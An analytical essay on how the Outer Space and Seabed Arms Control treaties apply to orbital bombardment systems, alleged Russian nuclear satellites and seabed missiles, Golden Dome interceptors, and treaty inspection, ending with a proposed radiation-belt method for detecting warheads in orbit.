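Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, announced the Soviet tests on 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the treaty entered into force. He said the tests did not violate it because the vehicles had carried no nuclear warheads and had come down before completing an orbit, and because the treaty did not prohibit developing or testing a system that could carry nuclear weapons. He also argued that Article IV was aimed at weapons kept overhead in peacetime "as a terror or blackmail threat", whereas a FOBS, like an ICBM, would presumably carry a warhead only in war.

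The next day Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, sent the White House a memorandum on the physics. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the altitude and speed to go all the way around, even if it is brought down early. State Department officials, who had not been told about the announcement in advance, argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited it to full orbits. The *Washington Post* reported the disagreement. Some members of Congress were angry, and allied governments complained in private.

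Spurgeon Keeny, on the National Security Council staff, granted that Welsh had made "an interesting technical point" but thought the drafters had not meant to cover FOBS. He was more worried about multiple orbits, which the Soviet missile could also fly. By stressing that a partial orbit was lawful, McNamara had implied that several orbits would not be, even if the vehicle was unarmed. Keeny advised the administration to stop drawing attention to the distinction until it had decided what to do about a multiple-orbit test.

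The White House overruled the State Department, which then went further than McNamara had by arguing that even a test with a live warhead would have been lawful. Its reason was that a "true" orbital bombardment system would keep its weapons in orbit more permanently.

Welsh was right about what an orbit is, but the ruling did not need the argument he attacked, because the absence of warheads was enough to clear the tests. For a FOBS armed and fired in wartime, the argument about peacetime threats is much better than the one about whether the weapon completes an orbit, and it fits the idea that Article IV is about stationing. But as The Space Review's essay on FOBS accepts, it would also excuse a weapon that completed several orbits if its owner launched it as an act of war. The legality of an orbiting warhead would then depend on whether a war had started, and in a crisis the government that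 launched it would be the first to decide that question.

The administration also had reasons unrelated to the treaty's text. It wanted Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was also planning nuclear-armed interceptors, including one meant to destroy FOBS warheads, and a strict reading might have covered those as well. A document from those weeks, which The Space Review attributes to McNamara and Buono attributes to Keeny, warned that accusations the United States could not prove would "degrade the Treaty in the eyes of the world".

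The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS launchers from 1968, stopped testing in 1971 and, according to Stein, dismantled the system in 1983. The American ruling has remained in place since then. In March 2018 President Putin presented a new missile, the RS-28 Sarmat, with an animation of a warhead taking the southern route. The State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but not of violating Article IV. China tested an orbital bombardment system in August 2021, which Stein describes as a way to get past any future American missile defences in space.

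### The alleged Russian satellite

Nobody in the 1967 debates disputed that keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit in peacetime would break the treaty. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing such a weapon. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, did so publicly that year, and President Putin denied it. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency published the same assessment. American officials have said that the weapon could destroy a whole network of satellites, such as Starlink, which gives Ukraine's army its internet connection.

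The accusation soon reached the UN Security Council, where in April 2024 Russia vetoed a US-Japanese resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit. In May the Council rejected a Russian draft resolution on weapons in space, and Moscow accused Washington of wanting to put weapons there, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Германски медии* recalls. The veto made Russia look as if it had something to hide, but it is not evidence that a warhead exists. The call not to develop such weapons also went beyond Article IV, which bans only putting them in space.

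Much of the suspicion has centred on Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite already in orbit. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026), its purpose was to test how radiation affects satellites. Such testing could be preparation for a nuclear weapon, but it would also help anyone trying to protect satellites from one. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (2026) that the United States eventually said the satellite carried nothing nuclear.

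The Defense Intelligence Agency repeated its assessment in a 2026 report that includes information up to July and is summarised in UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing nuclear weapons satellite*. The report describes a satellite under development, not one in orbit. In June, the head of Germany's Space Command, Major General Michael Traut, had already warned that Moscow was preparing to put nuclear weapons in space.

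In November 2026, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Russia could launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S within about 60 days. They said Russia had assembled the satellite several years earlier and was storing it near Moscow. According to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026), Germany's armed forces and foreign intelligence service were among those that believed a launch was possible, and several NATO countries had recently exchanged information about it.

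The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026) reported the Russian government's denial on 23 November. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the story "part of a propaganda campaign" and said that Russia's activities in space served exclusively peaceful purposes.

Western governments were careful in public. According to the Greek outlet Enikos' *ΝΑΤΟ*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz neither confirmed nor denied the reports but said they revealed how far Russia was apparently willing to escalate. A spokesman for his government said it took the reports very seriously but warned against excessive nervousness about hypothetical dangers. The German outlets relied on anonymous military and intelligence sources, and it was unclear which country had written the underlying assessments. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says their investigation corroborates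 earlier reporting by the American columnist David Ignatius, who had used the name Sputnik-S. Outsiders cannot check whether both accounts rely on the same intelligence, which would weaken the corroboration.

Podvig is much more sceptical. He called the evidence that Russia was planning something nuclear "extremely thin" and added that he was being generous. He also did not see Sputnik-S as new, because earlier reports had described Cosmos 2553 as the first of two satellites, with the second delayed.

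At the end of November 2026, the public record established that Cosmos 2553 was in orbit, that American intelligence believed Russia was developing a nuclear-armed satellite, and that Russia denied doing so. Nobody had shown publicly that Sputnik-S contained a warhead. IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Disrupt GPS and Electricity for Millions* (2026) noted that the reports did not establish that any such weapon was deployed or operational.

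Even if every detail of the German reports is true, Russia has not yet broken Article IV, because the satellite is still in a warehouse near Moscow. Porteous describes developing the weapon as a violation, but McNamara's ruling allows a state to develop one. Launching it would be a violation, and the FOBS precedent would not excuse it, because the satellite would stay in orbit in peacetime, which McNamara said the drafters had meant to outlaw.

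A nuclear explosion in orbit would do far more damage now than in 1962. In a paper released on 6 November 2026 and described by Cole, researchers from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton University modelled a one-megaton explosion 300 miles above the South Atlantic. They estimated that repeated passes through the radiation belt could disable about 98 percent of the satellites in their model within a week. They also expected about 20 collisions within two years, because disabled satellites cannot steer.

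A missile launched from the ground could cause the same explosion, and Article IV would not apply to it. Podvig says that keeping a weapon in orbit is not the best way to attack satellites there. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Russia regards destroying American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war, so the danger to them would remain even if Sputnik-S were never launched. The ban does prevent a state from keeping the weapon permanently in orbit, where it would threaten other countries' satellites in peacetime and could destroy them with very little warning.

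### Could a cloud of pellets be a weapon of mass destruction?

In late December 2025, reports described another suspected Russian weapon, this one non-nuclear. It would release hundreds of thousands of small, dense pellets into the orbits that Starlink uses and disable many satellites at once. Commentators call this a "zone effect" because the weapon attacks a region of space rather than a particular satellite. Some pellets might be only millimetres across, too small for tracking systems to detect, but at orbital speed they could still wreck a solar panel. A Canadian general, Michael Horner, observed that the pellets would threaten other operators' satellites as well as Starlink's. Little else about the weapon is public, and the accounts of it rest on intelligence services' suspicions.

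If Russia did build it, the treaty would allow it in orbit unless it counted as a weapon of mass destruction. Handel-Mazzetti argues that it could. In 1948 a UN commission defined the term to include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect". The diplomats who drafted the treaty would have known this definition. She argues that destructive effect in space should be judged by the effects on satellites and orbits, and that by this measure a large cloud of pellets resembles a nuclear explosion. Both disable satellites indiscriminately across a whole region and leave it dangerous for a long time.

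The 1948 wording supports her argument, but comparing the pellets with earlier weapons is harder than she allows. The commission compared future weapons with the atomic bomb and with poisons and germs, which people feared because they kill in great numbers. The pellets would kill nobody directly unless they struck a crewed spacecraft. Her criterion also has no clear threshold. China's missile test in 2007 left a cloud of debris that endangered every satellite passing through it, yet nobody established that the weapon was one of mass destruction. She classifies each weapon by its expected effects, so two governments with different models of the debris could classify the same weapon differently.

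The same definition fits some other non-nuclear weapons more easily. The Space Review's essay considers "Rods from God", a proposal for a satellite that would drop tungsten projectiles on targets on the ground. In theory, the projectiles could release about as much energy as a small nuclear weapon and kill as many people, so the case for calling them weapons of mass destruction is stronger than it is for the pellets.

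Even if other governments accepted Handel-Mazzetti's definition, Russia could avoid the ban by delivering the pellets by missile instead of by satellite. She acknowledges that a satellite carrying them would be unlawful because it would be in orbit, whereas a missile that scattered them on arrival would only pass through space.

### American interceptors

The United States is openly working on a conventional weapon for orbit. Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, is to include satellites that detect, track and destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Article IV allows this as long as the interceptors carry no nuclear warheads. The orbital system that the State Department ruled out in June 1967 would have done a similar job, but Article IV barred it because it would have carried a nuclear warhead.

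President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s also included plans for interceptors in orbit, but launches were too expensive and the technology was not ready. In one of its projects, Excalibur, a missile would have carried a nuclear device into space at the start of an attack, and the explosion would have powered X-ray lasers aimed at the enemy's missiles. By McNamara's reasoning, even this was compatible with Article IV, because the device would have stayed on Earth until the war began.

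Cheaper launches have since revived the idea of interceptors in orbit. Stein points out that anything built to shoot down missiles can also shoot down satellites, so a rival has reason to fear for its satellites as well as its missiles. If India's 1966 objection had succeeded, the United States would have to leave the treaty or amend it before deploying such interceptors.

In late 2026 the interceptors were still prototypes. The Space Force had awarded contracts to 12 companies in April, with $3.2 billion available for the prototype stage. In August, Jamison (2026) reported in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* that test flights were planned for 2027. Accounts of the companies' progress conflict. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, confirmed in August that all 12 had passed the first of four milestones (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Guetlein*).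 Unnamed sources later told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition after poor results in the first stage.

The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, which relays the Bloomberg report, says that no country has yet deployed such a system. The main obstacle is cost, as the Congressional Budget Office estimates that building and launching the network could take more than $700 billion. Guetlein has said he will abandon the interceptors if they prove too expensive, and the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned their cost and whether they are needed.

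## Nuclear weapons on the seabed

The Seabed Arms Control Treaty bans weapons that a state fixes to the seabed or leaves there, but not vessels that merely rest on it. A nuclear-armed submarine can therefore lie on the bottom for a week and then sail home without violating the ban. A similar question arises in space, where lawyers still argue about how long a warhead has to stay in orbit before it counts as stationed there.

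### Articles I and II

Article I, as reproduced in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), commits parties "not to emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed or in the subsoil. The treaty defines neither verb, but "emplant" suggests burying or anchoring something in the seabed, and "emplace" suggests setting it on top.

The ban also covers structures, launching installations and other facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". This makes the treaty stricter than the Outer Space Treaty, under which McNamara could judge the Soviet orbital tests of 1967 permissible because the vehicles carried no warheads. An empty nuclear missile silo on the floor of the Atlantic would still violate the Seabed Treaty. Parties also promise not to help or encourage any other state to do what Article I forbids.

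Article II sets the boundary at twelve nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast. Inside it, a coastal state may put nuclear weapons on its own seabed, and Dore notes that it may invite an ally to do the same. The first joint American and Soviet draft left other states' duties in this zone unclear, so critics feared that one country might lawfully place a weapon within twelve miles of another's shore. The final text applies the ban to foreign states within the zone, except on the seabed under the coastal state's territorial waters. Most states now claim territorial waters out to twelve miles, so the coastal state's sovereignty does far more than the treaty to keep foreign weapons out.

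The phrase "peaceful purposes" appears only in the preamble of the Seabed Treaty. The Soviet Union read it as "non-military", as it did in the Antarctic Treaty. Dore concludes that the phrase cannot mean "non-military" here, since the articles leave so much military activity lawful and the preamble calls the treaty only "a step towards" keeping the arms race off the seabed.

### How the United States and the Soviet Union reached a deal

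In the 1960s engineers were making the deep ocean easier to reach. Barry (1972), in *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*, expected new steels, titanium and reinforced plastics to let submarines work at 20,000 feet, and nuclear power to keep them there for long periods. The UN General Assembly set up a committee on peaceful uses of the seabed in December 1967, after a proposal by Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo. The Assembly left the military questions to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

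President Nixon's message about preventing a seabed arms race "before it has a chance to start" reached that conference on 18 March 1969. On the same day, the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that would have banned all military use of the seabed beyond twelve miles. The American draft, submitted on 22 May, would have banned only weapons of mass destruction, but starting three miles from the coast.

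The United States had two objections to full demilitarization, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. The Soviet draft would have banned the seabed listening systems that the United States used to track submarines and considered essential to its defence. American officials also thought verification would be almost impossible if it meant searching for every kind of weapon. A nuclear launcher, by contrast, would be large and elaborate, and a state would have trouble hiding its installation.

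The American delegation also argued that conventional weapons on the seabed would not be worth their cost. Dore replies that, if so, the United States had no reason to oppose a ban on them. To meet the objection about listening systems, Sweden proposed banning all military uses except passive defensive devices, and many delegations supported the idea. The American objection about verification still applied, because scientific and military sensors use similar technology and an inspector might not be able to tell them apart.

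The Soviet Union dropped its proposal for full demilitarization within seven months, which suggests that it had not expected the proposal to succeed. One lawyer whom Dore cites thought Moscow habitually made sweeping proposals it knew others would refuse while negotiating in earnest for limited measures. On 7 October 1969 the Soviet Union and the United States submitted a joint draft, after the Soviet Union had accepted the narrower ban and the United States had accepted the twelve-mile zone.

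Other governments made the United States and the Soviet Union revise their draft treaty three times. The first version let any nuclear power block an amendment, while the final one requires only a majority of the parties. States without deep-sea technology worried that they could not check compliance themselves. The first version let them ask another party for help, but they wanted the UN to assist as well, and the final text allows verification through international procedures within the UN. On 7 December 1970 the General Assembly approved the treaty by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru against and France and Ecuador abstaining.

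### Which weapons count as fixed to the seabed

The two governments explained in Geneva how they interpreted the ban, partly in unofficial statements that Dore reports, but they put none of these interpretations into the treaty.

The American delegate said that submarines should be treated like any other ships, so a submarine carrying nuclear missiles may anchor to the seabed or lie on it. Neither superpower would have signed a treaty that threatened its missile submarines.

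Vehicles that crawl along the seabed, which writers of the time called "creepy-crawlies", were harder to classify. Both governments said that the ban covered a crawler if it could move only in contact with the seabed and was specifically designed to use nuclear weapons. This test is weak because, as Dore points out, a nuclear-armed vehicle that could also swim would arguably fall outside the ban, even if it rested on the bottom indefinitely.

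A tethered nuclear mine floats above the bottom on a cable, but that is a poor argument for saying it is not on the seabed. The mine cannot navigate, so comparing it to a ship does not help the argument, and its anchor is part of a device built to use a nuclear weapon. A drifting nuclear mine would fall outside the treaty, though few navies would want a nuclear weapon they might lose.

Both governments said that a launcher designed for nuclear weapons was banned even if it could also fire conventional ones. Research stations and commercial installations remained lawful. Dore worries that a structure designed for something else might later serve as a launcher. Such a structure would become unlawful once its owner placed nuclear weapons in it, because Article I bans the weapons themselves.

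Both governments also said that the treaty did not cover nuclear reactors or peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet delegation had refused an exception for peaceful explosions in Antarctica. On the seabed, the exception did less harm because the Limited Test Ban Treaty already prohibited underwater nuclear explosions, although Dore considers it somewhat arguable whether that ban covers explosions beneath the seabed.

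Nobody discussed a case like Russia's Poseidon in 1969. Hertie School's *Security Tech Brief* describes it as an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead and is launched from a submarine. In 2018 President Putin linked it and other new weapons to the end of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The Seabed Treaty does not restrict a Poseidon travelling from its submarine to its target, because the vehicle is never fixed to the seabed.

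Analysts have also suggested that Russia might lay a version of Poseidon on the seabed and launch it from there. Covert Shores' *Poseidon Torpedo* identifies the weapons ship Zvezdochka as a likely vessel for placing and retrieving it, and says that putting nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond twelve miles would break the treaty. This is clearly right if the weapon sits in a purpose-built container, which would be a launching installation. If Russia laid it directly on the seabed, it could argue that Poseidon can propel itself and is therefore only resting there, like a submarine.

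In discussing the right of ships to pass through foreign territorial waters, The Strategist's *Russian nuclear torpedoes* asks whether an uncrewed craft like Poseidon is a vessel or a torpedo, given that "the vessel itself is the device". For the Seabed Treaty, Poseidon is better classed as a weapon. A submarine is a ship that carries nuclear weapons, whereas Poseidon is built to be destroyed with its warhead, so a state that leaves one on the seabed has emplaced a nuclear weapon there. But the statements in Geneva do not settle the point, and Russia could cite them in its defence.

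### Did anyone want missiles on the seabed?

Military planners had good reasons to consider putting nuclear weapons on the seabed. By the late 1960s, missiles with several warheads had made launchers on land more vulnerable, and weapons could be hidden in the sea. Water absorbs light, heat and radio waves, so sound is almost the only way to find an object at long range, and an object close to the bottom is hard to pick out even with sonar. In 1968 the naval technologist John Craven predicted that undersea weapons might develop into something like a crewed mine that moved slowly along the ocean floor.

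The American military once considered seabed missiles, according to Origo's *A tenger mélyén lapulhat Moszkva legújabb szuperfegyvere* (2026). It expected them to be cheap, long-lasting and hard for an enemy to destroy. But it would have been hard to send data to them or test whether they still worked without revealing their position. HuffPost's *Misiles nucleares en el fondo del mar* describes a 1980 Pentagon study, Project Orca, which considered silos anchored to the seabed that would rise and launch nuclear missiles. The United States had been a party to the Seabed Treaty for eight years by then, but it could still lawfully study such a system. HuffPost attributes the decision not to proceed to technical and strategic problems and does not mention the treaty.

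Submarines offered the same concealment with fewer of these drawbacks. An enemy who finds a submarine has to keep following it, whereas a silo stays where it is. A submarine's crew can check the missiles at sea and take them back to port for repair. Submarines cost far more, but both superpowers already had fleets of them when they signed the treaty.

The coastal exemption also suggests that the superpowers gave up little they wanted. For more than fifty years, any nuclear-armed state with a coast could lawfully have put missiles on the seabed within twelve miles of it, but none has openly done so. If the treaty had been the main thing holding governments back, some would probably have used the area it left open. The comparison is imperfect, because a narrow coastal strip is easier to search than an ocean, and a government might have kept a deployment secret.

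A review conference of the parties to the seabed treaty concluded in 1977 that its first five years had demonstrated its effectiveness. A second conference, in 1983, called it an important and effective measure, and a third confirmed those findings in 1989 and agreed not to hold another before 1996. These findings do not show whether governments complied because the treaty restrained them or because they had no wish to break it.

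### The alleged Skif missiles

If recent reports are correct, Russia may now want to base missiles on the seabed, an option the United States rejected. On 21 May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR, citing Western intelligence sources, said that Russia was working on a secret project to hide ballistic missiles there, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026). The missiles would sit several hundred metres down in silos or containers, and Russia could launch them by remote command.

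The Insider adds that the missile, called Skif, reportedly has a range of several thousand kilometres and is a modified Sineva, a type that Russian submarines already carry. NATO sources believe that Zvezdochka and a special submarine, Sarov, could install the silos. NATO and the Russian defence ministry declined to comment, and the Russian embassy in Berlin said it had no information.

Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of Russia's aerospace forces, claimed in 2017 that Skif missiles were already part of the arsenal, but nobody has confirmed this. The name is confusing because Hertie School and Covert Shores use "Skif" for a seabed version of Poseidon, which is not a ballistic missile. PISM's *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)* reports that some American and Polish experts have suspected that Poseidon itself was a cover story for a missile launched from the ocean floor.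 Outsiders cannot tell whether these accounts describe two projects or one.

Helge Adrians, a naval officer at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, thinks seabed missiles appeal to Russia because they would let it keep a nuclear deterrent while relying less on expensive submarines. But he expects serious problems with currents, silt, power supply and communications. The military historian Matthias Uhl thinks such weapons are more useful for frightening rivals than for fighting.

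Skif's legality would depend on where Russia puts it. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal says that the missile is meant for Russian waters, where the treaty would permit it. Dore cites Barry, who considered this coastal exemption the treaty's greatest deficiency, and Skif would be the first known weapon to exploit it. But the exemption covers only the first twelve miles from the coast. That is less than "Russian waters" might suggest, since a coastal state has rights to seabed resources out to at least 200 miles.

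### Military use of the seabed in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces use the seabed mainly to listen for submarines and to reach cables and pipelines. Russia has built a surveillance system called Harmony, which uses sensors on the floor of the Barents Sea to detect foreign submarines approaching Russian nuclear forces. ICIJ's *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet* found that, over about a decade, Western and Asian companies sold more than $50 million worth of sonars, underwater robots, fibre-optic cable and other equipment to a Cypriot company secretly linked to a Russian defence contractor. The Seabed Treaty allows Harmony for the same reason it allows the American listening systems. The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have banned any part of Harmony more than twelve miles from shore.

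Western governments are more worried about sabotage. In *Russia’s Blurry Line Between Science and Sabotage Beneath the Ocean’s Surface*, Aliyev (2026) again argues that NATO must act decisively to protect undersea infrastructure from Russia's "research" fleet. In September 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Russia Develops Untraceable Method to Disable Subsea Cables* reported that a joint NATO operation had found evidence that Russia's secret institute for undersea warfare had developed a new method for disabling cables.

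A drone waiting beside a cable with a cutting tool or a conventional explosive does not break the Seabed Treaty, because neither is a weapon of mass destruction. Other law would apply if its owner used it against the cable. States are free to lay cables on the high seas, and cutting those cables is hard to reconcile with other states' duty to show reasonable regard for that freedom.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, reserves the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Dore, who studied the draft, argues that the phrase does not exclude all military activity, since that part of the convention deals with mining and other uses of resources. The convention also lets states exclude disputes about military activities from its courts. The parties to the Seabed Treaty promised in Article V to keep negotiating further measures against an arms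 race on the ocean floor. The Soviet Union again proposed a complete ban on military activity there in July 1971, five months after the signing, but the parties have never agreed on one.

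## Inspection: who may look, where and with what

The four treaties differ widely in what they let inspectors do. Inspectors have the most freedom in Antarctica and no rights in Earth orbit. These rules affect a party's chances of detecting a violation. If Russia installed a missile silo on the seabed beyond the twelve-mile zone, for example, another party would have to find the silo before it could complain, and its chances would depend partly on what the treaty allows inspectors to do.

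### What each treaty allows

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty allows each of the 29 states with a vote at the regular meetings to appoint observers from its own nationals. The other 29 parties have no right to send observers. Observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent, including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. They need no invitation and do not have to give a reason. Voting states may also observe any area from the air. Under Article VIII, only an observer's own government can prosecute them for what they do on duty.

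Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and the host can take safety precautions and keep its work running. The article doesn't say how much notice is reasonable, and a host could use the time to move small items it wanted to hide.

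Article XII does not apply to orbit. Article X lets a state ask to observe the flight of another state's spacecraft, but as Porteous points out, it relies on voluntary agreements between the two states. Article IX provides for consultation when one state's activities might interfere harmfully with another's, but Cardellini Leipertz notes in *Passing Through or Power Play?* that it contains no agreed procedure, standard of proof or technical means for settling doubts about what a satellite carries.

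Under Article III of the Seabed Treaty, a party may first observe what others do on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, as long as it does not interfere. If it still has reasonable doubts, it consults the state responsible. If that fails, it notifies the other parties, and those concerned cooperate on further procedures, which can include inspecting the suspicious object. Finally, it may go to the UN Security Council. The owner has to agree to the inspection, so a party acting alone can look at a structure from outside but has no right to open it. Russia, the United States and China, which are among the states best able to build such a structure, can each veto action by the Council.

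Article 15 of the Moon Agreement comes closer to the Antarctic system. It still requires advance notice but omits the phrase about reciprocity, so a host could not refuse a visitor on the ground that the visitor's government had no base to show in return. A party may inspect on its own, with another state's help or through UN procedures. If it suspects a violation, it may demand consultations and, if those fail, ask the UN Secretary-General for assistance. These rules bind only the agreement's few parties.

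### The record in Antarctica

New Zealand made the first Antarctic inspection in 1963, and Australia, Britain and the United States soon made their own. Governments have since carried out several dozen, alone or in joint teams, and the treaty's secretariat in Buenos Aires keeps their reports. A team needs a ship or aircraft to reach stations that may be thousands of kilometres apart, so most of the 29 voting states have inspected rarely or never, and a remote station can go many years without a visit.

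No inspection team has reported a weapon or a military base. Since the parties agreed in 1991 on a protocol to protect the Antarctic environment, inspectors have spent much of their time on fuel tanks, sewage and waste. Rivals still admit each other's inspectors, as they did when Americans visited Australian, Chinese and Indian stations in January 2026.

A clean inspection record is strong evidence that large weapons are absent. An inspector could hardly miss a missile launcher or a squadron of combat aircraft, and aerial observation would help find one outside a station. The record is weaker evidence that equipment with both civilian and military uses, such as a satellite ground station, serves only civilian ones, because complete access to the site does not reveal who uses the data.

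### The bargain of 1966

American negotiators wanted similar rights on the Moon and asked for "full access at all times". According to the United Nations record of the Geneva talks in the summer of 1966, the Soviet delegate wanted the dates of visits to be agreed in advance and the visits to be reciprocal. The Soviet argument about safety was reasonable, since an unexpected arrival could endanger a crew that depends on the base to survive in a vacuum. But the Americans suspected that the Soviets were again refusing inspection in general. *The Province of All Mankind* explains that they feared a Soviet government which never visited anyone else's base would claim that nobody had a right to visit its own.

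The other main dispute was about tracking stations on Earth. A government that flies spacecraft needs ground stations in many countries to track them, and the United States had negotiated for sites in Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, among others. The Soviet Union proposed that any state which gave such facilities to one party should have to give them to all. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, feared that "relatives" of the United States would let in the Americans and shut out Soviet engineers.

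The host countries objected strongly. The American delegate argued, according to the United Nations record of a later meeting, that the proposal would benefit only the space powers, which could demand facilities from a smaller state without negotiating for them. Britain told the United Nations committee that it could not accept the proposal either. On 22 September Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told Soviet diplomats that his government could open its own territory but could not compel others to open theirs. He warned that if Moscow insisted, the United States and the Soviet Union might be the only countries to sign.

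Goldberg, the American ambassador, then offered a clause under which states would merely "consider" requests for tracking facilities. Gromyko told the Americans to "show more imagination". But Soviet officials had noticed that equal access might oblige them to accept American tracking stations on Soviet soil. They gave up the demand for equal access, and in exchange the United States accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits on the Moon.

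Neither government gave up much. The Soviet Union dropped a demand it was unlikely to win, and the United States gave up unrestricted access to bases that did not exist. According to The Space Review, the American delegation expected that any attempt to use the safety clause to evade inspection would be obvious. That is a fair point, because other governments would suspect a base that was always declared unsafe to visit. But the treaty does not provide for anyone to investigate their suspicions. The Soviet Union also got less than it had asked for, since the final text requires notice and consultation but does not require agreement on the date of a visit.

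When senators asked in 1967 whether the United States would be able to inspect a Soviet moon base, the administration said yes. But NASA estimated that its astronauts could land only near the lunar equator and walk up to half a mile from their craft. Its lunar orbiters could photograph any spot on the Moon in enough detail to show objects a foot across, and Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty does not require notice for a photograph. No one has yet tested the right to visit, because no state has built a lunar station.

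### Cyrus Vance's assurance

In 1966, neither side proposed access to spacecraft in orbit. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Like President Kennedy's advisers, they had spy satellites to protect.

The administration therefore needed to show that it could still look at Soviet satellites from outside. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, argued in February 1967 that the treaty restricts only potentially harmful interference with peaceful activities, and that looking at a satellite harms nothing. He added that a bomb in orbit would not be peaceful, so nothing would restrain a government from inspecting it. His first argument is sound, but the second is circular because the right to inspect a satellite would depend on already knowing that it carried a bomb. The State Department's legal adviser improved on the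 second argument that April, writing that "strong reason to believe" a satellite was carrying a prohibited weapon would justify closer inspection.

In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the United States could not verify the presence of weapons of mass destruction in orbit. According to Foster's memorandum, the country could easily detect satellites in low orbits and would very probably notice any launch, but it might be unable to identify a disguised weapon. The Pentagon suggested sending astronauts to inspect satellites, since the Gemini flights had shown that two spacecraft could meet in orbit. NASA pointed out that a satellite might be booby-trapped. The most promising project, an inspection satellite called Program 922 that might have carried detectors for nuclear material, lost its funding to the Vietnam War and never flew.

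Cyrus Vance, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, conceded to the Senate in 1967 that the Soviet Union could put a small number of nuclear weapons in orbit without the United States knowing, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. A White House background paper from December 1966 gives the reasoning. One weapon would not upset the strategic balance, and a useful orbital force would need many weapons and a large supporting organisation, which would be extremely difficult to hide. The military was more concerned, and General Wheeler told the same hearings that the United States must intensify its efforts to detect nuclear weapons in orbit, according to *The Orbital Bombing System*, a text from the period in the CIA's online archive.

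Vance was applying what American officials call "effective verification". Gleason, a former Air Force officer at the Aerospace Corporation's policy centre, explains that in arms control the United States has asked only to detect, in good time, any cheating that might change its strategic position, and has never required perfect verification. The orbital ban met that standard in 1967, when the feared weapon was a bomb aimed at a city. The Soviet Union already had missiles that could hit cities more accurately, so a few more warheads in orbit would have added little.

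Vance's argument that small-scale cheating could safely go undetected fails for a weapon meant to destroy satellites, because a single warhead hidden in orbit would give a government the whole capability. The suspected Russian weapon, if it exists, is of this kind.

### Using the radiation belt to find a warhead

A warhead emits little radiation, which is hard to detect against the background in the inner Van Allen belt, a natural zone of trapped particles. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) proposes using the belt's radiation to produce a detectable signal from the warhead. Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled a thermonuclear weapon on a satellite in the same orbit as Cosmos 2553, about 2,000 kilometres up.

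Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and knock out neutrons. A few of these neutrons fly upwards and decay inside the belt, each leaving a proton that the magnetic field can trap for a long time. The most energetic protons are concentrated roughly 1,800 to 3,700 kilometres above the equator, so the satellite passes through them on every orbit.

When such a proton hits a heavy atomic nucleus, it knocks out neutrons, a process called spallation. For a thick piece of uranium, the average number of neutrons per proton is roughly

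Y = 50 (E − 0.12),

where E is the proton's energy in billions of electronvolts (GeV). The formula applies from 0.2 GeV upwards. A proton of 0.2 GeV releases about four neutrons and one of 1 GeV about 44. A thermonuclear weapon is a good target because its radiation case, the shell around the explosive parts, is thought to bring the device's weight to more than 100 kilograms, mostly uranium. Danagoulian calculates that it would give off about 91 billion neutrons in six hours, or three orbits.

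A small inspector satellite would fly 4 kilometres below the suspect satellite and try to detect neutrons from it. Its detector would be about the size of a 9U CubeSat, a satellite built from nine ten-centimetre cubes. It would have two layers, ten centimetres apart, each with 900 small plastic blocks that flash when a neutron strikes them. Protons and electrons from the radiation belt also make the plastic flash, so thin diamond sensors would cover each block above and below. A charged particle triggers the diamond on its way in, whereas a neutron usually passes through undetected, so the electronics would discard any flash that coincides with a signal from the diamond.

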